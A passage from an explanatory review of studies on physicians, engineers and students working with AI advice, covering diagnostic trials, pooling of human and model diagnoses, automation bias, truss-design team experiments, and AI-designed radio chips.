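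Even physicians who used an AI scored below many AI systems working alone, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy. When physicians used the AI, they had only 1.8 exchanges with it on average, though longer conversations did not predict better plans. They often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Sometimes the physician thought of an appropriate action that GPT-5.4 missed, which is the kind of complementary error that synergy requires.

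Wu and colleagues calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had included all the valuable suggestions the physicians left out. These combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and the AI's advice in those conversations. Adding an appropriate action always raises a score that isn't already perfect, so the improvement on the physicians' plans was guaranteed. The combined plans could still have failed to outscore the AI's advice, so the fact that they did outscore it suggests that the physicians had contributed something useful of their own.

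The calculation is hypothetical because it uses the specialists' ratings to decide which suggestions were valuable. The physicians did not have those ratings and had to judge each suggestion themselves. Accepting every suggestion would have meant accepting the AI's bad ones too. The combined score is therefore an upper limit that assumes physicians can tell all the good suggestions from the bad ones.

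In one case, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with steroids and antihistamines beforehand, a slower infusion, and a check of her vital signs every 15 minutes. The first answer is better by the raters' list, but the second is detailed and cautious in tone, and a generalist who saw only that one could easily find it convincing.

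The scoring probably favors the AI somewhat. Eight language models generated the possible actions, which physicians then condensed and reviewed, so a physician may have received no credit for a good action that none of the models generated. The automated grader can also count a step as missing if the physician thought it too obvious to write down. Both problems would lower physicians' scores relative to the AI's, and might also make assisted physicians look better than they should, because their plans borrow from a language model.

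### A randomized trial on rare diseases

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, ran a trial that avoids the main weakness of the PULSE study. They randomly assigned 84 Chinese physicians from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR, a language model for diagnosing rare diseases. The physicians first diagnosed five real cases unaided, then reviewed the same cases with their assigned tools. Seventy-six physicians finished the trial.

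Unaided, the two groups of physicians got 11.5% and 13.3% of diagnoses right. The first group improved to 28.0% with internet search. The second reached 49.4% with both internet search and RaDaR, which was 21.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Physicians with RaDaR took no longer per case.

Without a control group, the second group's whole gain of 36 points would have been attributed to RaDaR. The control group gained 16.5 points without it, by searching the internet and thinking about the cases again. Some of the specialists' improvement in the PULSE study probably has the same explanation, but Huang and colleagues used different cases and physicians, so the amount need not be 16.5 points.

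The trial confirms that AI suggestions can greatly improve physicians' accuracy. Both groups were physicians, so the trial cannot show whether physicians using RaDaR are more accurate than RaDaR alone. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR alone on records from the hospital that supplied the trial cases, and its first five suggestions included the right disease for 67% of patients. But the physicians had to commit to one diagnosis per case, which is harder than listing five, so the 67% is not comparable with the physicians' 49.4%.

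Physicians also rated how confident they were in their diagnoses. The control group got 144 of 200 diagnoses wrong, 39 of them (27.1%) with high or very high confidence. The RaDaR group got 91 of 180 wrong, 60 of them (65.9%) with high or very high confidence. Per 100 cases, RaDaR reduced errors from 72 to 51 but raised confident errors from about 20 to 33.

A confident error can do more damage than a hesitant one, because an unsure physician is more likely to order another test or ask a colleague. The trial did not follow patients, so it is unknown whether the harm from the extra confident errors would have outweighed the benefit of the extra correct diagnoses. These errors are a good reason to record physicians' confidence as well as their accuracy in future trials.

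### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the better-known risk of giving physicians an AI's suggestions, and it is a concern in all these studies. The confident errors with RaDaR are consistent with it, as are the correct diagnoses that specialists abandoned after reading PULSE's answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis.

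Physicians also ignore good advice. After seeing PULSE's answers, the specialists still missed up to 10 of the 47 diagnoses it got right, and NOHARM's physicians left out valuable actions that were on the screen. Judging by the scores, ignoring good advice currently seems to do more harm than following bad advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's analysis raised the clinician's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, so a clinician who refused to look at it would have lost more than they gained. But this depends on the AI being right more often than the physician, and with a worse AI, automation bias would do more harm.

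Both are failures of checking, in which the physician accepts a wrong suggestion or rejects a right one. A general warning to be more skeptical would probably reduce the first failure and increase the second, and encouragement to trust the AI would do the reverse. A junior specialist who is right in 35% of cases should overrule an AI that is right in 57% only when something in the case makes the specialist's answer more likely to be correct, and recognizing such cases takes knowledge of the disease.

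Reading an AI's answer critically is also a poor way to notice what it has left out, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. In NOHARM, the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. To find an omission, a physician has to think about the case independently. Writing down one's own plan before reading the AI's may therefore help, although doing so brought no measurable benefit in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

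Wu and colleagues doubt that physicians can keep reviewing the AI's answers for every patient, because case-by-case oversight takes too much time and attention. They expect hospitals to move toward auditing AI systems instead. As the AI gets more accurate, its remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot, and physicians have less reason to expect one in the answer they are reading.

Physicians in these studies worked from written cases. They could compare a suggestion with the record or look it up, but they also could not examine the patient or order another test, which are their best ways to check a diagnosis. In practice, a test can sometimes confirm or rule out a suggestion. Chen and colleagues describe a patient who had an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body for 16 years. Genetic tests on blood had found nothing. When the researchers later ran RaDaR on the records,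 it suggested, from the first visit onward, a condition caused by mutations in the gene PIK3CA. The patient's physicians had not considered that condition until the fourth visit. Such mutations often occur only in the affected tissue, and a test of that tissue supported the diagnosis.

Biochemical, tissue or genetic tests had likewise confirmed the diagnoses in the PULSE study. If each patient could safely have been tested for all four of PULSE's suggestions, a physician would have found the right disease in 65 of the 82 cases. The senior specialist ranked the right disease first in 54.

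## Pooling the diagnoses of physicians and AI models

Physicians who read an AI's suggestions and then decide usually end up no more accurate than the AI. In pooling, physicians and AI models diagnose the same case separately, and a formula, rather than a physician, combines their answers into one ranked list. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that lists pooled from physicians and models were more accurate than the lists of either alone. This synergy occurred even though four of the five models did better than the average physician.

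### Merging the lists

The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and trainees write up cases and diagnose each other's. Zöller and colleagues used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from about 3,700 physicians, 59% of them residents. An editorial board had vetted the correct answer to each case before anyone attempted it. The five models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, Meta's Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and OpenAI's GPT-4. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses for every case.

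Pooling diagnoses requires recognizing that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" are the same diagnosis. Zöller and colleagues matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary with more than 83,000 disorders and their synonyms. After a program standardized the spelling, 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models' matched an entry word for word. For the rest, a small language model chose the entry closest in meaning. The researchers tested this model on diagnoses that had already matched exactly, and it chose the same entry 99.4% of the time. Those diagnoses were easier, though, so it probably made more mistakes on the rest.

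The formula scores each diagnosis on a list by dividing the weight of whoever proposed it by its rank, then adds up each diagnosis's scores across the lists. In the invented case below, the AI has a weight of 1.6 and lists five diseases, while the physician has a weight of 1 and lists only two.

| Disease | AI's rank | Physician's rank | Pooled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |
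| Pneumonia | 1 | – | 1.6 |
| Heart failure | 3 | – | 0.53 |
| Pericarditis | – | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bronchitis | 4 | – | 0.4 |
| Asthma | 5 | – | 0.32 |

Pulmonary embolism moves to first place because both the physician and the AI listed it, and pericarditis replaces asthma in the top five. If each had named only one disease, the formula would have repeated the AI's answer whenever they disagreed. Pooling one physician with one AI therefore helps only because the formula uses their lower-ranked suggestions. In larger groups, two physicians who agree can also outvote an AI.

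Zöller and colleagues learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and measured accuracy on the other four fifths, repeating this with many different splits. Each group member started with a weight of 1. When a member got a case right, their weight rose by the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of two, a member's weight rose by 0.5 when only that member was right, and didn't change when both were right. All physicians shared a single weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases. Even with equal weights, mixed groups generally did better than individual physicians or models.

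### Cases that only the physician solves

The best model listed the right disease among its five suggestions in 66% of cases, and the weakest in 46%. When a model did not list the disease, an individual physician did 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and usually ranked it first.

The 30% to 38% is a share of the cases that a model missed, and the paper's percentages imply that the low end belongs to the best model. That model missed 34% of all cases. The physician listed the right disease in 30% of those, or about 10% of all cases, so at least one of the two listed it in about 76% of cases. Pooling could not do better than this for the pair, because a pooled list can contain only diseases that one of them proposed. The table gives this limit alongside the scores of physicians and models on their own.

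| Who diagnosed | Right disease in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| Weakest model | 46% |
| One physician | 51% |
| Best model | 66% |
| Five physicians, pooled | 78% |
| One physician and the best model, pooled | more than 66%, at most about 76% |
| Five physicians and the best model, pooled | more than 78%, at most about 85% |

Five physicians together did better than the best model, though they cost much more. A group of physicians gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another physician.

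The comparison is a bit unfair to the physicians, who were free to stop after one diagnosis while each model always gave five. The editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value, which would leave out both very rare diseases and routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the gains as an upper limit on what pooling would achieve in practice. They also had to exclude cases with images because some models could not process them.

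Pooling all five models helped, and the result was better than 85% of individual physicians. But two models agreed with each other more often than a model and a physician did, and the difference was especially large when both were wrong. Adding one physician to all five models still improved the list, so the physician contributed something the models had not.

### The arithmetic of complementary errors

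Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and an expert in 60%. How much the expert could add depends on which cases each gets wrong.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Only AI right | Only expert right | Neither right | Highest possible score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert is right only where the AI is | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Errors are independent | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% | 92% |
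| Never wrong on the same case | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the expert is right in 60%, and their errors are independent, then both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of cases and at least one is right in the other 92%. If the expert is right only where the AI is too, the expert cannot raise the score above 80%. The average scores are the same in every row, so no one can tell from the averages alone whether synergy is possible.

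The physicians and models in the study by Zöller and colleagues fell between the first two rows. If the errors of one physician and the best model had been independent, at least one of them would have listed the right disease in 83% of cases. The actual figure was about 76%, because a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

To reach the highest possible score, someone would have to pick the right answer in every disagreement. An expert who makes the final decision gains by overriding the AI only if the expert is more likely to be right when the two disagree. In the example with independent errors, the AI is right in 32 of the 44 cases where exactly one of them is. An expert who always keeps their own answer scores 60%, one who flips a coin in every disagreement scores about 70%, and one who always defers to the AI scores 80%.

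To do better than 80%, the expert has to be selective about overriding the AI. If the expert overrides it in 9 of the 12 cases where this helps and in 8 of the 32 where it hurts, the score rises to 81%. With 9 good overrides and 12 bad ones, it falls to 77%. (Overrides don't change the score when both the expert and the AI are wrong.) The expert's override rate in the cases where overriding helps has to be more than 32/12, or about 2.7, times the rate in the cases where it hurts.

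This gets much harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the expert is still right in 60%, and their errors are independent, then in every 100 cases there are 3 that only the expert solves and 38 that only the AI solves. An expert who corrects the AI in all 3 but wrongly overrides it in 4 of the 38 makes the result worse than the AI's alone.

An expert who is usually worse than the AI might still be better at diagnosing tropical infections, or know something about the patient that isn't in the record. The expert should override the AI when they disagree on such cases.

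### When a person makes the final decision

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision.

The effect sizes are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the pair did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average assisted person above about 74% of unassisted people.

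| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pair against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, producing open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

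The pairs' average loss of 0.23 against the better partner may be slightly overstated, because whichever partner scores higher in an experiment has probably also been a little lucky. But luck can hardly explain a loss as large as 0.54 where the AI was better, particularly when pairs gained 0.46 where the person was better.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident the AI was, did not significantly change how well the pairs did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead giving the AI only the parts of the work it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments had set such a division in advance. Their pairs did better than either partner alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

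These experiments tested earlier systems. The last ones appeared about three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so hardly any can have used a model that good. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and most had people choose from a fixed set of options, which a physician starting from a patient's symptoms doesn't have. The average of −0.23 is therefore weak evidence about how a physician would do with a current model. The difference between cases where the AI was stronger and cases where the person was stronger is more likely to last, because it depends on how the two compare rather than on how good either is. If it does last, then as AI improves, the pair will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks.

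Newer studies of language models have mostly found the same. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that those with a language model were more accurate than those without one, by a g of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). The gain is much smaller than the 0.64 in the older experiments. It is also evidence only of augmentation, because the comparison does not include the model working alone.

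Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarize two papers published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026: a meta-analysis by Guoyong Wang and colleagues on collaboration between people and language models in clinical medicine, and a review by Mingyang Chen and colleagues on diagnosis and triage. Clinicians with a model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the gain varied with the model, the study and the type of case. Bokov and colleagues also warn of a substantial risk of bias in the studies, including a tendency for journals to publish the favorable ones.

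Where researchers did score the AI alone, it usually scored highest. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on the HIFA health information forum, summarizes a review of 52 clinical studies. Medical AI improved clinicians' performance, especially that of juniors, but the teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), which tested a language model for rare diseases, physicians improved substantially with the model's help but still scored lower than the model alone.

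*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it could have scored far higher by copying its answers.

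An article in Medical Economics concludes from such results that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. This is a fair conclusion from experiments in which the physician has the last word, but when Zöller and colleagues added physicians' diagnoses to those of models that were better than the average physician, accuracy rose. The harm seems to come from how the physician's opinion is combined with the AI's, at least while the physician still solves some cases that the AI does not.

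### Why a formula can gain where an advised expert does not

A physician who has read the AI's answer is no longer an independent source. Bokov and colleagues cite two studies of this influence. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the advice did not prevent this. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. If a physician who would have solved a case alone abandons the correct answer because of the AI, the pair loses one of the few cases in which the physician could have corrected the AI.

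Physicians who make a diagnosis before reading the AI's output form their answer independently, but they may then cling to it. In the 52 clinical studies, clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they had already made up their minds. Goh and colleagues suspected that the physicians in their trial had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this. According to epocrates, people with a lot of expertise are the most reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice. This casts some doubt on the idea that experts know best when to overrule an AI, since they may do so out of reluctance rather than for a good reason.

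A formula avoids both problems. It uses the answer the physician gave before any contact with the AI, so the AI cannot have influenced it, and weights that answer based on how often physicians have been right on other cases. The weight does not depend on how persuasive anyone's explanation is or how sure the physician feels.

The formula also works better when the hypothesis space is large. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and two physicians are each right in 60%, with independent errors. Each gives one answer. We accept any answer that at least two of them share, and otherwise use the AI's.

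On the yes-or-no question of whether a patient has a particular disease, the rule scores only 74%, less than the AI alone. Out of 100 cases, the AI gets 20 wrong. Both physicians are right in 36% of those, so the rule gains 7 cases. But both are wrong in 16% of the 80 cases that the AI gets right. Since there are only two possible answers, they then agree and outvote the AI, and the rule loses 13 cases. A sensible weighting would stop the physicians from outvoting the AI, but the score would then be 80%, the same as without them.

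Now suppose the question is which disease the patient has, and there are so many possibilities that two wrong answers never match. The rule still gains the 7 cases, because right answers still match. It no longer loses the 13, because the two physicians now give different wrong answers and the AI's answer stands. The rule scores 87%, although nobody has become better at diagnosis or at judging the others' answers.

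Wrong answers sometimes coincide, since some diseases look alike to everyone. But Zöller and colleagues found that a physician and a model were less likely to share a first choice when both were wrong than they were overall. A large hypothesis space makes it harder to test every candidate, but it also makes agreement between independent sources much stronger evidence that they are right.

The formula ignores people's reasons, so if one physician notices that a patient has just returned from a region with malaria, it scores "malaria" exactly as it would score a guess. A person reading the same answer could check the patient's travel history and see that the physician is right. Pooling works well when everyone is making a judgment without decisive evidence, but a clue that settles the case is a good reason to override both the AI and the pooled diagnosis.

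Pooling also takes up physicians' time, because at least one of them has to diagnose every case without help. Zöller and colleagues mention a less time-consuming arrangement, in which a physician and a group of models diagnose independently and a second physician comes in only if they disagree or the first physician is unsure. This saves the most work on easy cases. It would miss errors that the first physician and the models share, but a second physician would catch those only if they didn't make the same errors.

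### Stronger models

The five models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are far better at diagnosis. Nobody seems to have published a test of the same formula with current models. The closest study is by Lam and colleagues in *Lancet Digital Health* (2025), which the trade article *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarizes. It used 35 recent cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital and five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1.

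Lam and colleagues had resident physicians first list their own diagnoses, then gave these lists to the models along with the case and let the models merge them. A single physician's list sometimes made a model more accurate and sometimes less. Pooled lists from several physicians consistently made the models more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first and to include it at all. This suggests that physicians still had something to add to a model as good as o1, but the study had only 35 cases, and a model that has read the physicians' diagnoses may adopt their mistakes. The residents' diagnoses also improved when they saw o1's list.

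Zöller and colleagues' own results suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve. Adding physicians helped the weakest model most and the best model least, because a better model misses fewer cases and those it still misses are also harder for physicians. Physicians listed the right disease in about 38% of the cases that the weakest model missed, but in only about 30% of those that the best model missed.

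In the 2026 results that EconoTimes reported, MAI-DxO solved 83% of the journal cases, so it missed about 17 in every 100. If physicians could solve 30% of those, pooling would add at most 5 correct diagnoses per 100, and fewer if the remaining cases are harder still. For a serious disease, 5 in 100 may well be worth a physician's time. But it would take an experiment to find out whether the number is 5 or close to zero, and the experiment would have to include a pool of several different models without physicians, in case that does equally well.

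A hospital that pools diagnoses would also have to decide how to use the merged list. Zöller and colleagues propose testing it as advice to the physician responsible for the patient. That physician would again decide after seeing the advice, and could lose some of the accuracy gained by pooling.

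## Engineering teams designing a bridge truss with AI advice

Engineers make many small decisions as they design, and an AI can advise on each one. *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (Zhang, Raina and colleagues, 2021) tested such advice on teams designing a truss. The AI, which was weak by today's standards, helped weak teams for a while and made strong teams perform worse. This is some evidence against the idea that the best people gain most from AI because they know when to overrule it.

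### The task and the AI

A truss is a frame of straight bars joined at their ends, and many bridges have one. Its designer decides where to put the joints, which joints to connect and how thick to make each bar. Thicker bars are stronger but heavier, so the designer aims for a high ratio of strength to weight.

It is easy to check how good a particular truss is. The horizontal and vertical forces must balance at every joint, so a simple truss with 12 joints gives 24 equations, which a computer solves almost instantly. Finding out whether a much better truss exists is far harder, because there are so many possible ones. A team can therefore know exactly how its truss performs without knowing how much better it could have been. (Engineers can at least see what each bar is for, which is more than they can say of some AI-designed radio chips.)

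The members of each team worked together remotely. Some teams had advice from a deep-learning system and others did not. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the problem.

Raina, McComb and Cagan (2019) developed the underlying AI in *Learning to Design from Humans*. It learned from sequences of images showing how people built trusses step by step. Given a picture of an unfinished truss, it predicted what a human designer would do next, and image-processing software turned the prediction into a design move. The AI had no explicit goal of making trusses strong or light, but it still produced efficient ones, presumably because the people it imitated had been trying to.

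AI advice helped low-performing teams, but only until the problem changed. It worsened the performance of high-performing teams both before and after the change. According to *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Carnegie Mellon, the AI-assisted teams as a whole did better than the human-only teams at first, then did the same or worse.

### Why the strong teams did worse

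The advice may not have been good enough to help the strong teams. Raina's *Publications* page describes the AI as "trained to imitate average humans." Suppose a strong team would score 80 on its own, a middling team 50 and a weak team 20. If the AI's suggestions would score 50 and each team ends up halfway between its own score and the AI's, the scores become 65, 50 and 35. The weak team gains 15 points, the strong team loses 15, and the average stays the same. This requires only that the strong team not notice that the advice is worse than its own ideas.

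McComb, Boatwright and Cagan (2023), two of whom had worked on the truss experiment, contradict this account in *Focus and Modality*, which describes the AI as better than humans at designing bridges. Both descriptions could be true. In the 2019 comparison with human teams, groups of AI agents built whole trusses without people, and a suggestion made partway through someone else's design might be much less useful. But if the strong teams really were better than the AI, their loss conflicts with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people who were better than the AI usually gained from working with it.

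Another explanation, mentioned on Raina's page and in the university's summary, is cognitive overload. Designers may have had too much to attend to once the AI's suggestions were added to the truss and their teammates' messages. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the AI reduced the mental demand on designers in high-performing teams, whereas overload would have increased it. Raina also blames an ineffective interface, which could have done harm without overloading anyone.

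Misplaced confidence fits the data better. Zhang and colleagues describe an "illusion of success" among designers in the high-performing teams with AI. McComb and colleagues write that the better designers became "lethargic", relying too much on the AI and too little on their own insights. People who think less and believe they are doing well have little reason to look for a better truss. Calculating the strength of their current truss would not prompt them to look, because it may be decent.

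Lower mental demand is only weak evidence of lethargy, though, because the AI was meant to save people effort. McComb and colleagues describe a later experiment by Song and colleagues in which an AI also took over part of the work. Those teams used the time they saved to think, and they explored more designs. They performed better than teams without AI and adapted better when the problem changed.

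The best designers also seem unlikely to be the ones who rely on the AI too much. In another experiment that Raina lists, where some AI teammates posed as humans, average designers overestimated the AI's ability, while high-performing designers trusted humans more. To separate complacency from bad advice, researchers would have to give strong teams suggestions clearly better than their own ideas. If the teams still did worse, poor advice could not be the reason.

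Later in 2021, the group built an AI that combined imitation with a search that looks one move ahead. Raina reports that it performed 200% better than average humans, including on a variant of the truss problem it had not seen before. Strong teams would probably lose less by following advice of that quality, but the AI might then do better working alone.

The illusion of success does not seem to depend on the AI being weak. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports a study led by Aalto University in which ChatGPT users across the board overestimated how well they had done, especially those who considered themselves more AI-literate. Colombatto (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found that people who relied on an AI's advice gave more detailed answers but did not check its output thoroughly and missed key information.

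### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistakes

In two further experiments, members of the same group had people work alone with an AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, used chess puzzles. Their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), covers 100 participants with 30 puzzles each. For each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, received feedback on it, and then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. During the experiment, the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 80% to 20% for some participants and raised it from 20% to 80% for the others, without telling them.

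Whether participants accepted a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves rather than in the AI. When the AI's bad advice led to a bad result, they often blamed themselves. They then trusted their own judgment less, accepted more of the AI's suggestions and got more bad results.

The feedback may have encouraged this, because it covered only the final move. A participant who replaced a good move with the AI's bad one learned that the final move was bad, but not that their own would have been better.

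When people blame themselves for the AI's mistakes, they check its suggestions less, because they can catch a bad one only by taking their own judgment seriously when it conflicts with the AI's. If the AI's mistakes make people doubt themselves, they check less just when it is performing badly. Seeing the results would normally correct misplaced trust in an adviser, but in this experiment it often lowered people's trust in themselves instead. A simple remedy to try is telling people, after each decision, whether their first answer was right.

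*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analyzes the first 20 problems of the second experiment, which used trusses. One hundred mechanical engineering students chose the next change to an unfinished truss before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. A good final choice earned 5 points and a bad one lost 5. The AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the rest.

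On a scale from −100 to 100, the students' unassisted choices averaged −36 in one group and −34 in the other, so they were right about a third of the time. They would have done well to accept nearly all of the good AI's advice and very little of the bad AI's.

Among students with the bad AI, the less confident ones accepted more of its suggestions. This was true even of the confidence they reported before the first problem, so the AI's mistakes cannot fully explain the link. Skill was practically unrelated to how often students accepted suggestions, with a correlation of −0.03 with the good AI and −0.04 with the bad one. Skilled students may still have chosen better suggestions to accept, since these figures only reflect how many they accepted. But with the bad AI, confidence was mostly unrelated to skill, so the students who rejected more suggestions were not reliably the more skilled ones.

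The correlation between students' skill and their final scores was 0.33 when the AI was bad and only 0.11 when it was good, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Substitution would produce this pattern, because a person's skill hardly matters if the advice is much better than the person. But with 50 students in each group, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance.

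Chong and colleagues conclude that the students were also overconfident. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' average self-confidence was between 0.39 and 0.49, while their skill, converted to the same scale, was 0.17 or 0.18. The conversion seems to contain a mistake, because a score of −36 on a scale from −100 to 100 becomes 0.32, not 0.18. The gap is therefore much smaller than reported. The two measures are also hard to compare, because a student who rates their own ability as "neutral" is not predicting that they will get half the problems right.

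The self-blame cycle is less clear for trusses than for chess. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a bad AI made chess players less confident in themselves, but the AI's accuracy did not affect truss designers' self-confidence at first. Their self-confidence fell only when the accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved. The designers also drew wrong conclusions from feedback, but not simply by blaming themselves for bad advice.

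### Later experiments with design teams

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment, so the evidence that AI harms strong design teams comes from a single study. *Human-AI collaboration by design*, which surveys the mixed findings on AI in design, cites only that study as evidence of this harm.

Later work by overlapping groups of researchers has been more favorable to AI. Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues (2021), in *When faced with increasing complexity*, randomly assigned 37 people to design drones with an AI's help and 33 to design them without it. The AI looked for drones similar to the current design and offered several, each the best on one measure, such as range or cost. It had learned from progressively better designs rather than from average people. It helped most with moderately complex goals and less with the hardest ones, which set strict requirements for range, payload,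 cost and speed at once. Participants worked alone, so the experiment could not show any effect on teamwork.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues, which McComb and colleagues summarize, is closer to the truss study. It compared teams of five people with teams of three people and two AI agents. Midway through, the researchers changed the problem to one the agents had not trained on. The mixed teams then had to communicate more with the agents, but they earned about as much profit as the human teams both before and after the change. The agents therefore substituted for two of the five people without a measurable loss in average profit, though the strongest teams could still have earned less with agents.

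In a more recent truss experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), the AI had a vote. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), each of 175 engineering undergraduates worked through 30 problems with two AI teammates, called Alex and Taylor. Each member of the team proposed a next move and then voted for one of the proposals, and the team made the move that won the majority.

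A single AI that was often wrong made a team perform significantly worse. Weighting the votes by past accuracy, as Zöller and colleagues did with diagnoses, would have reduced the bad AI's influence. The students did not mind much when the AIs outvoted them, provided the result was good. But their self-confidence did not consistently track whether the team's move was better or worse than their own, so they too seem to have learned the wrong lessons from feedback. Each team had only one person, so the experiment could not test whether AI harms strong human teams.

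Experiments outside engineering design have not settled the question. Smashing Magazine's *The "Bug-Free" Workforce* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers from Harvard, Columbia and Yeshiva University in which automation also lowered team performance. The losses were especially large in low- and medium-skilled teams, nearly the reverse of the truss result. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled the "AI", yet teams with it still did worse than human-only teams, especially on hard tasks. Some of the harm in such experiments may therefore come from how people treat an AI teammate, regardless of how good its contributions are.

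Most of the design experiments used students. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, tested generative AI on professionals developing solutions to real problems in their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one research and development (R&D) specialist and one commercial specialist. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced solutions, so the AI supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. That would be useful to most specialists, but an outstanding engineer's lopsided proposal might be better than a balanced one. A comparison between departments cannot show whether the company lost any such proposals by using AI.

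## Radio chips whose shapes engineers cannot explain

The AI in the truss experiments suggested one change at a time to a structure that any engineer could read. In radio chips, AI now lays out whole pieces of metal by itself. Many of these layouts work very well, although engineers cannot say what most of the metal is for. "Humans cannot really understand them," says Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group behind many of the designs, in a remark Live Science put in its headline. Engineers can still measure a finished chip to find out whether it does its job, which raises the question of why they would need to understand it.

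### Working backwards from the behavior

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Besides transistors, they contain shaped pieces of metal that filter signals, divide them, or pass them from one part of the circuit to the next. At these frequencies, a small change in the metal's shape can greatly change what it does. An engineer usually starts from a known shape, called a template, and adjusts its dimensions in simulation until it behaves as required. According to *Dall-EM*, a paper from Sengupta's group, templates exist for simple jobs over a narrow range of frequencies, but many complicated jobs have none.

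Inverse design starts from the desired behavior and works back to a shape. Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published their version in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. For each frequency of interest, the engineer specifies how much of an incoming signal should bounce back and how much should come out at each of the other connections. The candidate shapes are grids of square pixels, each either metal or bare. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta explain in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* that such a grid can represent an antenna of almost any shape, including ones that no template would suggest.

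The grids ranged from 10 by 10 pixels, on a square 200 micrometers wide, to 25 by 25 pixels, on a square 500 micrometers wide, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the *Nature Communications* paper. A grid of n pixels has 2^n possible patterns, so the smallest grid has 2^100, or about 10^30, and the largest has 2^625, or about 10^188.

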